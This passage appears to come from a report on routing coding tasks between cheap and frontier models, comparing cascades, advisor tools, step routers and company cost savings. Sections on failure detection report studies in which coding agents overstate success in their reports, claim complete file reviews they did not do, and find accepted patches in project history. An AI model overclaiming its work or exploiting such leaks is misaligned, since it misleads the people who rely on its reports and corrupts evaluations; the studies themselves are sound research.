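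These percentages cover only failures that at least one of the three responses could repair. GPT-5.4 nano solved roughly half of about 27,300 problems on its first attempt, and none of the three responses could repair its failures on about another 30%. The test excluded those failures, which make up about 60% of all first failures. With them included, always escalating would have repaired about 27% of first failures and the budgeted router about 29%. A deployed router would also spend money on these unrepairable failures, and the published costs don't include that.

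The router's input included labels that most teams lack, giving the source collection, difficulty and type of algorithm. In one comparison, these labels raised the repair rate from 65.6% to 69.7%. Chance also affects which model succeeds. In 28% of the repairable failures, only the cheap model succeeded, but GPT-5.4 had a single attempt at each and might have solved some of them on a second.

A team with a reliable check can try more than one response to a failure. Replanning first and escalating only if that fails would cost about 0.55 cents, the same as the router without a limit. The overlaps He and colleagues publish imply that this sequence would repair at least about 90% of the test failures, compared with the router's 81.7%. The cost estimate assumes that GPT-5.4 costs no more on the failures that remain after replanning. He and colleagues didn't test such sequences, and they name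 the limit of one response per failure as a weakness of their study.

Whether the cheap model should revise or start afresh seems to depend on the model. GPT-5.4 nano did much better with a fresh plan. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), new attempts likewise beat self-repair in Qwen coding models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. But when He and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the cheap model, revising repaired 76.0% of failures and replanning repaired 65.1%.

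### Whether models know they have failed

Where no useful test exists, a cascade could use the model's own estimate of how likely its work is to be right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during the run, and after reading the finished patch. The copy could inspect the code but couldn't run the tests.

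All three models greatly overestimated the chance that their finished patches were correct. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average and solved 35% of the tasks. Gemini estimated 77% and solved 22%, and Opus estimated 61% and solved 27%. A threshold can correct for a constant bias only if the model gives lower estimates for its failures than for its successes, and these models hardly did. Opus's estimate almost always fell during a run, whether or not the run went on to succeed, from an average of 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. A cascade that escalated when the estimate fell below 50% would have sent nearly every task to the stronger model.

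Asking the copy to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one task, an agent added a missing field to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. In an ordinary review, the copy estimated an 85% chance that the patch would succeed. When asked to look for bugs, it found that a later function would still drop the field and estimated a 25% chance, and the patch failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost an average of 52 cents a task, compared with 23 cents for ordinary ones. In the study by NS and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 attempted a SWE-bench Pro task for about 11 cents, so either kind of review could cost more than the work it checks.

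AUROC puts most of the signals on one scale. For a pass/fail gate, it equals the average of the share of failures caught and the share of good work accepted. The test rows below use that calculation. The tasks and models differ between rows, so only large differences mean much.

| Signal | Tasks | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that came with the task | Short Python programs | 0.82 to 0.85 | Berlanga |
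| The agent's own tests | New features | about 0.54 | Wang and colleagues |
| Trained predictor, after one to four steps | SWE-bench Verified | 0.59 to 0.62 | Son and colleagues |
| Model's estimate before the work | SWE-bench Pro | 0.53 to 0.64 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Model's estimate during the work | SWE-bench Pro | 0.49 to 0.64 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Model's estimate of the finished patch | SWE-bench Pro | 0.51 to 0.58 | Kaddour and colleagues |
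| The same, when told to look for bugs | SWE-bench Pro | 0.55 to 0.64 | Kaddour and colleagues |

Tests that somebody else wrote are clearly the best signal for when to escalate, and the other signals are close to guessing. Elapsed time has no comparable score. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that long runs mostly reflect hard tasks, so time could still be a reasonable sign that a task needs a stronger model, but by then the money for the cheaper model's run is already spent.

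Other models are also poor judges of whether an agent has succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether language models could identify runs in which an agent claimed success but had failed. None of the five judge models scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with any of the five prompting methods tried. Simple detectors that count words, trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, scored 0.83 there and 0.95 on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps. The judges seem to have responded to confident closing language instead of checking what had changed. A team with records of its own failures might do better with a small trained detector than with a frontier model, though neither benchmark involves repairing a repository.

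An agent's final report can't replace a check of its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users disputed them, and found that 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. That sample includes only claims that users caught. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) instead examined runs in which twelve models were told to review a set of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the model didn't read every file. In four-fifths of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

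Agents may also carry on after they have seen that they can't succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blocked solvable repair tasks, for instance by making the source files read-only. When only outside help could remove the block, the agents found enough evidence of it in 98.6% of runs, yet in about a third they kept going until they ran out of steps. Adding a tool for handing the task to a person cut that share from 34.0% to 6.7%. These blocks were faults in the environment, which are easier to recognize than a bug beyond the model's ability. Even so, the tool helped Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 a lot but made almost no difference for Qwen3-Coder-30B, the small open model. That model rarely used the tool, so a cascade that relied on it to ask for help would seldom escalate.

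## Experiments that split one task between two models

A team can have two models share a task from the start instead of escalating after a failure. One model can advise the other or delegate work to it, or a router can choose a model at every step. Most of the results so far come from firms that sell models, agents or routing software.

### A cheaper model with an advisor

In April 2026, Anthropic added an advisor tool to its developer platform. A cheaper model, such as Sonnet or Haiku, runs the task from start to finish and can call a stronger model, such as Opus, as an advisor. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, the cheaper model sends an empty request, and Anthropic's server gives the advisor the whole session so far, including instructions, file contents and test output. The advisor can't open files or run anything. It returns a plan or a correction, usually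 400 to 700 tokens long, which is added to the cheaper model's conversation before it continues. The cheaper model therefore has to choose when to call the advisor but doesn't have to phrase a question.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and cost 11.9% less per task than Sonnet 4.6 alone. Some secondary accounts incorrectly give the saving as relative to Opus alone, which would be a much weaker result. The scores are averages over five runs of 300 problems, so the gain is about eight problems per run.

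The comparison changed both the advisor and Sonnet's thinking. When Sonnet worked alone, it could adjust how much it thought, but Anthropic turned its thinking off when it had an advisor. Thinking is billed as output, so turning it off could explain some or all of the saving. It is less likely to explain the higher score, because less thinking would normally lower a score on work like this.

Two other benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 command-line tasks) and BrowseComp (1,266 web-research questions), give better evidence that advice can save more money than it costs, because thinking was off in every run. Anthropic reports that on both, Sonnet with an advisor scored higher and cost less than Sonnet alone. According to the documentation, such savings occur because good advice reduces the number of tool calls, which keeps the conversation shorter.

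Advice from Opus raised Haiku 4.5's BrowseComp score from 19.7% to 41.2%, but also increased the cost. Anthropic's comparison implies that Sonnet alone scored about 58% and cost nearly seven times as much as Haiku with its advisor.

At December 2026 prices, consulting an advisor model can cost more than running the model that does the work. The 20-turn session from the earlier caching example costs 27 cents on Sonnet 5.5 and 99 cents on Fable 5.2. Suppose Sonnet calls Fable after five turns and again at the end, and each of Fable's replies takes 1,600 tokens including thinking, which Anthropic says is typical. Fable reads 20,000 tokens for the first call and 48,000 for the second, all at full price. The calls cost 22 and 45 cents, which brings the session to 95 cents, almost as much as using Fable throughout. With Opus 5.5 as the advisor, the two calls cost 34 cents, still more than Sonnet's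 own work.

In longer sessions, advice makes up a smaller share of the bill, because Sonnet processes the whole conversation on every turn, while the advisor processes it only when called. Anthropic offers caching for the advisor's input but recommends it only for conversations with about three or more advisor calls.

According to the documentation, developers can now use newer pairs, such as Haiku 5.5 with Opus 5.5, but the benefit shrinks as the cheaper model's ability approaches the advisor's. The gain from April may therefore not apply to a pair closer in ability.

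### A frontier model that delegates

Cognition launched Devin Fusion in June 2026. ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* (2026), a third-party summary of Cognition's launch post, describes two agents that run side by side. The main agent, a frontier model, plans, interprets unclear requirements and reviews the result, but otherwise reads and does as little as possible. It delegates work to what Cognition calls a sidekick, a cheaper model with its own tools.

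Each agent keeps one conversation for the whole session, so it can use its own cache. If the main agent instead started a new helper for every job, it would have to supply the background each time. Cognition had earlier tried a tool similar to Anthropic's advisor and found that every call resent the full context at the uncached price.

Fusion can also change models during a session. Small classifiers signal when a different model would suit the work better, and Fusion switches when the conversation has grown so long that the harness has to replace it with a summary. The summary makes most of the old cache useless anyway, so switching at that point adds little cost. In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, Martin (2026) also advises Anthropic's customers to switch models at that point.

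Delegation saves money only if the two models don't read all the same text. In *The State of Model Routing* (Yan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026), a panel discussion, Cognition co-founder Walden Yan points out that a team pays three times for a file that three models read. In Fusion, the main agent therefore receives file names and short summaries from the sidekick instead of every tool result.

Waiting for a helper can also be expensive. Martin notes that if the main agent waits more than five minutes for a test run, its cache can expire and it has to store its conversation again. For a 48,000-token conversation on Fable 5.2, storing it again costs 48 cents, while reading it from the cache costs one cent.

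Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) gives results from August 2026 on FrontierCode 1.1, which grades whether a change is fit to merge. Both Fable models ran at medium effort.

| Setup | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 62.8 | $5.84 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63.6 | $2.68 |
| Devin Fusion | 63.2 | $1.43 |

Fusion scored within half a point of Fable 5.1 and cost 47% less. The June version cost 35% less than frontier models, according to ZenML. It scored 47.9, compared with 44.8 for GPT-5.5 and 48.8 for Opus 4.8. With Fable 5 as the main agent, the saving was 41%.

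Replacing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 saved $3.16 per task, or 54%, without a second model. Cognition calculates that a task on Fable 5.1 would have cost $4.99 at the old price for cached text, so the cut in that price accounts for $2.31 of the saving. A team that measures the saving from delegation against an old frontier model will therefore credit delegation with savings it could get just by switching to the new model.

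Cognition's headline comparison also leaves out two cheaper options, the sidekick's model working alone and the frontier model at a lower effort setting. Without results for the sidekick's model alone, nobody can tell whether Fusion beats the blind-mixing line. As for lower effort, Martin reports that medium effort and shorter messages cut the cost of Opus 5.5 on SWE-bench Verified by about 24%. But lower effort can be a poor substitute on hard tasks. On the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, Fable 5 scored 30.9% at maximum effort for $19.00 a task, and only 11.5% at low effort for $5.35.

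FrontierCode is Cognition's private benchmark, so outsiders can't check whether the company tuned Fusion to it. Cognition acknowledged in its launch post that routers often overfit to particular benchmarks.

### Testing whether a cheap step breaks a later one

Some steps in a hard task may be as simple as a file search, so a router could choose a model for each step. But a cheap model's search could miss one of the shop's export functions and cause the run to fail ten steps later. *TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk by rerunning tasks with cheaper models at individual steps.

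Yang and colleagues started with 40 SWE-bench tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 had solved. If a run had taken nine steps, for example, they reran the task with a cheaper model on the first step and the strong model on the other eight. If the final change still passed the tests and the run took no more than nine steps, they kept the cheaper model for step one and moved on to step two. If not, they tried the next tier up. Each new choice therefore had to work with all the earlier ones. Testing every combination of four tiers over nine steps would take 262,144 runs, while this method needs only a few dozen.

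The 40 runs contained 336 steps. Half of them needed the top tier, the cheapest tier was enough for 28%, and the rest needed a tier in between. In the benchmark's other work, mostly single function calls, meeting summaries and questions about documents, the cheapest tier was enough for 94% of the steps.

The method could assign a coding step to too high or too low a tier. Opus first flagged steps as unsuitable for a cheaper model, and Yang and colleagues left those at the top tier without trying a cheaper one. They also rejected any cheaper choice that made the run longer, even if the task still succeeded and cost less. Both rules make the top tier seem necessary more often than it is. But a cheaper tier counted as sufficient if any of up to three models in it succeeded. In one check of 33 steps, trying three models found a cheaper option for 28, while trying one model found it for 15. A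 team that uses one model per tier would therefore see more failures than it would expect from the labels.

Yang and colleagues then tested routers in live runs on 100 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified, paying the real price of every call. At each step, the routers chose among Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Router | Solved, of 100 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (always Opus 4.6) | 74 | $54.73 |
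| UncommonRoute, trained on the step labels | 75 | $25.66 |
| UncommonRoute, fixed rules | 73 | $172.56 |
| SR-KNN, an existing router with default settings | 75 | $55.61 |

The trained router matched Opus at 47% of the cost. It is a simple classifier that uses the latest request and a few facts about the session, such as the number of messages. The same software with fixed rules cost three times as much as Opus alone, and the fourth router saved nothing. Choosing a model at every step can therefore cost more than using one model.

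Cache losses limit how much a good step router can save. In one 13-step example, Yang and colleagues used cheaper models for the first eight steps, a top-tier model for the next three and the cheapest tier for the last two. The ninth step cost 3.7 cents because the top-tier model had to read the whole conversation for the first time, compared with one cent when the top tier had also done all the earlier steps. That step made up 64% of the mixed run's cost, though the mixed run was still 40% cheaper overall.

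The live test doesn't include any of the three cheaper models alone. In the experiment by Son and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 62.4% of the full benchmark at 4.5 cents a task. If it did as well on these 100 tasks, splitting them randomly between DeepSeek and Opus at a total cost of $25.66 would solve about 67, eight fewer than the trained router. But Gemini 3 Flash is stronger than DeepSeek and costs about a tenth as much per token as Opus, so it might have come close to the router by itself.

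The 100 tasks come from two projects, Django (82) and Astropy (18), and are too few to rule out a real loss of several percentage points. Commonstack AI publishes both the benchmark and UncommonRoute, the router that did best on it.

A strong model, Opus 4.6, did badly when Yang and colleagues had it choose a model tier for each step. It chose the top tier for only 7 of the 147 steps labeled as needing it, so all 40 coding runs included at least one step below the required tier. Opus had to answer with a single digit, without reasoning first, so the test doesn't show how well it could do with a better prompt.

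### Choosing a model by the kind of step

LiteLLM tested a simpler rule that needs no training. Khalil's *Subtask-Specific Routing* describes a router that sorts an agent's tool calls into reading, editing and testing. It sends reading and searching to DeepSeek V4 Flash, testing to Claude Haiku 4.5 and editing to Claude Opus 5 at high effort. Claude Sonnet 5 handles the opening turns, before there are enough tool calls to classify.

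Khalil reports that the router cut the cost of solving nine SWE-bench Verified tasks by 46%, from $2.82 with Opus 5 alone to $1.51, although the router took 205 turns and Opus took 112. The comparison includes only tasks that both setups solved, so the equal success rate follows from the selection and doesn't support Khalil's claim of equal quality at lower cost.

Running all 12 tasks in the full test through the router cost $3.12, so the three left out of the comparison cost $1.61, more than the other nine together. Khalil doesn't report which setup failed on those three or how much Opus cost on them. If Opus had cost its average of 31 cents on each, the router would have saved 17% over all 12 tasks. The saving could be larger, since Opus probably cost more than its average on hard tasks. Khalil acknowledges that 12 tasks are a small sample.

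| Model | Work | Share of turns | Cost, 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Reading and searching | 73% | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Testing | 10% | $0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Opening turns | 3% | $0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Editing | 14% | $2.56 |

With the router, Opus took one turn in seven but accounted for 82% of the cost. Each of its turns cost 4.7 cents, compared with 2.5 cents when it worked alone. Part of the difference probably comes from reprocessing the conversation after each switch, and the three extra tasks may also have had longer conversations.

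The router changes models only after two consecutive tool calls of the new kind, so that one stray file read during editing doesn't trigger a switch. With one call per turn, the model that was reading the code also writes the first two edits. The rule therefore suits long edits better than short ones. On a two-line repair such as the comma bug, DeepSeek could make the whole change before the router switched to Opus.

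### What happens when the cheaper model misses a problem

In all these designs, the cheaper model may continue with a wrong approach without any sign that it needs help. The designs differ mainly in who can step in.

| Arrangement | Who decides when the frontier model works | If the cheaper model misses a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's advisor | The cheaper model, unless its instructions fix the moment | Nobody steps in before the next call |
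| Devin Fusion | The frontier model, which stays in charge | The frontier model may spot it in a summary or a progress check |
| Trained step router (Yang and colleagues) | A classifier, before each step | The classifier may pick the frontier model next, but it doesn't judge the work so far |
| Router by kind of step (Khalil) | Fixed rules based on recent tool calls | The frontier model takes over after the first edits, whatever state the work is in |

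The advisor design depends most on the cheaper model. Anthropic says that without extra instructions, cheaper models tend to call the advisor too rarely on coding tasks. In its tests, a reminder before the second turn raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about seven percentage points but had no measurable effect on Sonnet. But on work where the model would normally have first called the advisor at turn seven or later, a reminder at turn two was associated with a drop of three to four points, perhaps because the advisor had little to read that early.

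Anthropic instructed Haiku to call the advisor before its first edit on every task, even a one-line edit, and its pass rate on an internal coding benchmark rose by about 7.5 points. With this rule, the call no longer depended on Haiku identifying a task as hard. A similar rule lowered scores on a web-research benchmark by about four points, so it suits coding better than looking things up.

Cognition had the same difficulty with its own advisor-like tool, which it called a "smart friend". According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), which summarizes Cognition's account, the company first paired its fast SWE-1.5 model with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This saved time and money, but SWE-1.5 was too weak at deciding when to call Sonnet and what questions to send. Sharing the full conversation with the stronger model helped, as did having the cheaper model send broad questions, such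 as what to do next. The stronger model also needed instructions, because when the answer depended on a file that neither model had opened, it tended to speculate instead of telling the cheaper model to read the file.

A later model, SWE-1.6, did better but still fell short of what Cognition wanted. The tool worked best between two frontier models, Claude and GPT, because they had different strengths in debugging, writing tests and handling images. But pairing two expensive models loses most of the savings.

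In the panel discussion, Yan says one reason to keep a frontier model in charge is that small models don't reliably recognize when a task is beyond them. He describes a cheap way to supervise them. If the harness has to call the main agent every few minutes to keep its cache alive, it can use the same call to have the agent check whether the sidekick is making progress. But the main agent mostly sees summaries, and studies have found that coding agents often overstate in their reports how well the work went. The main agent may miss a mistake that the summary leaves out unless it also inspects the code or runs the tests.

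In one arrangement used by GitHub's *Project HydraFusion*, the cheaper model doesn't have to ask for help. One model drafts a change, a model from a different family reviews it without editing anything, and the first model revises once. HydraFusion chooses among this arrangement, a single model and a cascade. GitHub reports frontier-level quality with substantial estimated savings in offline tests on three coding benchmarks, but that result is for the whole system and doesn't show how much the reviewer contributed.

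Another weakness of routers that switch at each step is that the frontier model inherits the cheaper model's conversation. When Ganz and colleagues had a stronger model continue from a cheaper one's full conversation, it solved fewer tasks than when it started over. For example, if DeepSeek has spent 20 turns reading the wrong module, Opus inherits a conversation mostly about that module.

### Which steps a cheaper model can do

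The labels from Yang and colleagues don't support the assumption behind Khalil's router that reading and testing are easy and editing is hard. The table below covers four kinds of step, nearly all from coding tasks.

| Kind of step | Steps | Cheapest tier was enough | Top tier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files or functions | 85 | 39% | 40% |
| Reading files | 55 | 31% | 44% |
| Editing code | 88 | 44% | 44% |
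| Testing and debugging | 129 | 21% | 55% |

Editing needed the top tier about as often as reading did. Testing and debugging needed it most often, although Khalil gave testing to Haiku, which Yang and colleagues rank below the top tier. One explanation is that this category includes diagnosing test failures, which can be harder than writing the repair. A search can also be difficult if it determines which part of the code the agent will change.

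The two results don't directly contradict each other. Khalil's reading model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is newer than any DeepSeek model that Yang and colleagues tried. His router could also take extra turns, which their method ruled out, and it took nearly twice as many turns as Opus. Cheap models may be able to explore a project well enough if they can read more files as they go. SuperScout also gave the exploration to a small model and found no clear benefit from the resulting notes, but that model had only 7 billion parameters.

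Three examples from Cognition's launch post, which ZenML relays, suggest that the amount of judgment in a step matters more than its type. One task was to convert JavaScript code to a newer style and check it with a slow test suite. Delegating the test runs to the sidekick cut the cost by 62% with no loss of quality. Another was to remove a monitoring library from many Go files, which takes consistency but little thought, and delegation saved 32%. The third was to build a complex web interface feature with many small design decisions. Delegation saved money there too, but the sidekick made some of those decisions and the quality fell.

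These examples come from a seller, so they illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is. They also help explain why testing can look easy in one study and hard in another. Running a slow test suite is mostly waiting, so a cheap model can run it and report which tests failed. Deciding whether a failure comes from the new code, an old bug or a bad test takes more judgment, so a team has more reason to use the frontier model for that.

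## What companies found in their own work

Most of the experiments so far used public benchmarks, which may differ from a company's own code in programming language, size and quality of tests. Some companies have therefore tested models on their own past changes, and others have published how their spending changed after they moved work to cheaper models. Most of these companies offer routers, gateways or cost-tracking software to customers.

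### Replays of past tasks

In 2026, Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering teams and their use of AI, replayed 211 of its own past tasks. For each task, it restored the code to its state just before the accepted change and gave the task to six combinations of model and harness. It then scored every patch from 0 to 100% against the accepted change, judging correctness, approach and fit with the surrounding code.

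One pairing had the highest average score, the lowest cost and the shortest running time, but it produced the best patch on only 84 of the 211 tasks. Faros concludes that it is the wrong choice for the other 60%, and that a router needs information about the repository, the kind of work and its complexity.

The numbers don't quite support that. If the six pairings were equally good, each would come first on about 35 tasks, so luck alone doesn't explain the leader's 84. But Faros doesn't report repeating the runs, so some of the other pairings' wins may be the kind of luck that inflates a per-task oracle's score. Luck also widens the gap between the best and worst pairings, which Faros puts at 43 points on average and more than 70 on many tasks.

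The most useful result is that the two leading pairings scored 56.8% and 56.6%, but one cost $0.92 a task and the other $1.78. A team using the more expensive pairing could move all its work to the cheaper one, without any routing, and get about the same quality for about half the money. Faros advertises a 50% cut in cost per task from this experiment, which is close to the saving from that switch. It doesn't report testing a router that had to choose a pairing before seeing the results.

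The best pairing of coding agent and model varied by part of the codebase. Claude Code with Kimi K2.6 did best on AI and agent tooling, with an average score of 41.9%, and Claude Code with GLM 5.2 did best on user interfaces and reports, with 66%. The leader on simple tasks also differed from the leader on complex ones. Some of these leaders might change in a second run, because splitting 211 tasks by part of the codebase, kind of work or complexity leaves few tasks in each group. The results seem to conflict with the SWE-bench studies, in which strong models mostly solved the same tasks, but the small groups make that conflict uncertain.

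The scoring may also unfairly favour models that tend to fix bugs the way Faros's engineers do, because a patch can lose points for using a different but equally good approach.

Faros reran the comparison two weeks later, after a provider fixed a caching fault, and all the pairings' win rates changed. Faros takes this as a reason to keep repeating such tests. The changes may also be a sign that chance affects the scores, because a caching fix should change cost and speed but not the quality of a patch, unless the fault had been cutting runs short.

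The data and AI company Databricks tested coding agents on tasks built from recent changes that people had made to its code, and scored them with hidden tests (Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*). The team rewrote each change's description to state the goal without explaining the solution. They checked every task by hand and rewrote tests that were too strict, such as one that demanded an exact string of text. Some early scores looked suspiciously high, and the team found that the accepted change was still in the project's history, where agents could find it. Databricks cut off access to the history for later runs. Sun and colleagues found the same leak in SWE-bench Pro.

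| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per task | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | $1.94 | $2.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | $2.09 | $2.58 |
| GLM 5.2 | about the same as Opus | $1.28 | about $1.47 |

Sonnet 5 was the worst value of the three models. Opus 4.8's tokens cost about 1.7 times as much, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens as Opus and solved fewer tasks. The open-weight GLM 5.2 was in the top group for quality and cost a third less per task than Opus.

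The choice of tasks may have helped GLM, because Gaba and colleagues kept only changes that were confined to a few modules and had good tests. On SWE-bench Pro, smaller models fell furthest behind on changes across many files, so GLM's tie with Opus might not hold for larger tasks.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, took a similar approach. According to Faros, Ramp's private benchmark, Ramp SWE-Bench, consists of 80 tasks taken from the company's own code changes. For each task, Ramp restored the code to its state before the change and hid the accepted patch. It then confirmed that the tests failed before the change and passed after it, and had language models check each task for fairness. It also ran a series of models on the tasks and discarded those that didn't help distinguish between the models. A person reviewed the remaining tasks.

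The discarded tasks were presumably those that every model solved or every model failed. Removing them makes it easier to rank models, but it also makes the gaps between models look larger than they are in everyday work. With 80 tasks, the 95% margin of error for a model that solves half of them is about 11 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a poor model but too large to separate two good ones.

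Ramp runs all models in the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent. This isolates the effect of the model, but engineers don't usually work in that harness, and the choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. In the Faros replay, Opus 4.8 scored higher in Claude Code than in OpenCode, an open-source harness. GLM 5.2 scored about the same in both but took 321 seconds a task in one and 620 in the other. Databricks compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses with a simpler one, Pi, using the same models at the same effort. Quality was the same, but costs differed more than twofold in some cases, mainly because Pi sent the model about a third as much text per turn. Arize's *How I cut coding agent costs with model and harness routing* cites a test by the software company Composio in which DeepSeek V4 Flash passed between 14 and 17 of 30 tasks in each of four harnesses, while the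 cost per solved task varied by a factor of 2.7.

### What companies report saving

Databricks found from its logs of coding sessions that about a quarter of its engineers' requests were of low complexity and about 60% were of medium complexity, but engineers used the most expensive models by default. After the benchmark, Databricks decided to send more routine work, such as changing a configuration setting, to models in the class of Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini. It also began offering GLM 5.2 for everyday coding. Gaba and colleagues still see a need for the strongest models in deeper design work.

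In *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* (August 2026), Wendell, Bhatia and colleagues describe how Databricks tried to control its coding costs, and compare experiences with Stripe, Coinbase, Uber and Ramp. They describe exponential growth in spending but give no dollar totals. Software Engineering Daily's *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* (2026) reports that thousands of Databricks engineers use AI tools.

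Wendell and colleagues credit the largest savings to adopting more efficient models soon after release. But not every new model is worth adopting. Stripe tested Opus 4.7, found it more expensive than Opus 4.6 and not meaningfully better, and didn't offer it to its engineers. Databricks found a similar rise in cost from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

Databricks also built a router into its AI gateway, the software that handles all its model requests. Wendell and colleagues report that the router cuts the average cost of a task by more than 30% and roughly matches the quality of the most expensive model available to it. But in the company's own benchmark, GLM 5.2 cost 34% less than Opus 4.8 at about the same quality, so using GLM for everything might save as much, although the two figures come from different measurements. Databricks would have to compare the router with GLM alone to show that the router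 adds anything. The company also has a commercial reason to favour the router, because it offers the gateway to customers.

Databricks saved more by changing its harness and cache settings than by using its router. The changes cut generated tokens and the associated costs by almost half, and the company observed no loss of quality.

Databricks also limits spending, though it rarely cuts anyone off. *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend*, by Agrawal, Cao and colleagues, describes daily and monthly budgets that engineers can raise themselves. According to Wendell and colleagues, an engineer who spends a lot may have to confirm a warning, ask for approval or continue on a cheaper model. The switch to a cheaper model depends on how much the engineer has spent, not on how hard the next task is.

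Uber doesn't sell a router, and it has published more detail than most companies. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reports that weekly users of Uber's AI agents grew sevenfold between February and August 2026 and requests grew 9.4-fold, while total spending has been fairly stable since April. For one model, tracked separately to exclude the effect of switching models, the cost fell by 34% per 1,000 requests and by 52% per session.

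Press accounts credit these savings to cheaper models. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that a router sends each task to the model with the best balance of cost and ability. Gergely, in the engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, thinks open-weight models probably brought the biggest gain. But a fall in the cost per request on one model can't come from using a different model. It probably came from other changes Medisetty lists, such as summarizing conversations at 400,000 tokens, setting reasoning effort to medium and keeping descriptions of unused tools out of the conversation. The fall in cost per session could include savings from moving work to cheaper models, depending on how Uber counts it.

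Another of those changes was to keep the cache for longer. Uber's engineers often left a session idle for more than five minutes, long enough for the cache to expire, so Uber now pays extra to keep it for an hour. Cache misses can be expensive even when they are rare. In a sample dashboard that Medisetty shows, the cache hit rate is 95%, yet misses account for $1,098 of the $4,162 spent.

Uber uses cheaper models for some work. Helper agents that the main agent starts for small, well-defined jobs run on a weaker model by default, an arrangement similar to Devin Fusion. Medisetty calls this the most effective of Uber's default model settings. Uber also picks one model for each type of automated job, such as code review, using a benchmark built from real code changes with known bugs. Gergely reports that in this test the most expensive open-weight model cost $0.30 a review, while frontier models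 cost $0.50 to $2.50. Medisetty reports that switching models made the reviews cheaper and more accurate. He still lists dynamic routing as work in progress, so the router Axios describes may be these fixed choices by type of job.

Gergely also quotes a statement from AT&T that the cost of some advanced tasks, such as coding, fell by as much as 56% after it adopted LiteLLM's router. He reports that AT&T cut its AI bill by 56% with a 2% loss of quality, but the 56% in the company's statement is the best result, not the average. AT&T's developers still use the newest models to write code and give cheaper ones lighter work, such as summarizing submitted code.

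Ramp reports that its router cut the company's spending on language models by 30% across more than 100 uses. These extend well beyond engineering and include reading invoices and sorting support tickets. Ramp's model guide assigns GPT-5.4 Nano to very simple tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna to routine work on a tight budget, GPT-5.6 Terra to everyday coding and GPT-5.6 Sol to complex tasks. These are the seller's labels, and the guide gives no test scores to support them.

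Ramp's *Introducing Router.com* reports that customers save 40%, but some of that may not come from changing models. The router sometimes buys the same model at a provider's discounted rate. Responses at that rate are normally slower and less predictable, so the router uses it when they are arriving as fast as responses at the regular rate. The router can also choose a model for each turn. In one coding session, it used Luna for 58 turns and Sol for the last five. Ramp doesn't report what the session would have cost on Sol alone or whether the result was equally good.

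### Two workflows at Arize

Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems. One of its engineering interns tried splitting two regular jobs among several models. The first was a bot that searched the company's code for a critical bug each day and proposed a fix. When Opus 5 did all the work, each run cost about $100. In the new version, Kimi K3 runs the job, cheaper models do supporting work such as finding files, and Opus 5 only gives advice. A run now costs $15 to $20.

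The intern cautions that although the team kept merging some of the bot's fixes, it didn't run repeated, matched trials, so nobody knows whether the cheaper version finds as many bugs, or equally serious ones. At $17.50 a run, five or six runs of the cheaper bot cost about as much as one run on Opus, so its model bill per merged fix is lower if its success rate is at least about a sixth of the old one. That leaves out the cost of the time engineers spend rejecting bad fixes, which could easily exceed the savings if the cheaper bot proposes many of them.

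The second job was a security scan of the whole codebase. A cheaper model directed 50 to 60 helper agents, and a frontier model advised it. The scan cost about $100 and reported more than 20 possible high-severity problems. The intern estimates that Fable 5 alone would have cost between $1,000 and $2,000, but nobody ran that version. A person also had to confirm that each reported problem was real. The intern suggests measuring the cost per confirmed problem, including failed runs and the time people spend checking.

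### What the savings are compared with

A reported saving depends on an estimate of what the company would otherwise have spent, and the firm reporting the saving often chooses that estimate. LiteLLM reports saving 51% on 272,876 requests from more than 450 users between April and August 2026. The requests cost $11,736, and LiteLLM calculates that they would have cost $23,985 if its most expensive model had handled all of them.

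But people who choose their own models don't send everything to the most expensive one. If these users would have spent $15,000 without the router, the saving would be 22%. The calculation also seems to assume that the expensive model would have used as many tokens as the cheaper ones did, although stronger models sometimes need fewer. A language model compared 143 of the router's answers with those of the model then in use, and judged 126 of them (88.1%) at least as good and 17 worse.

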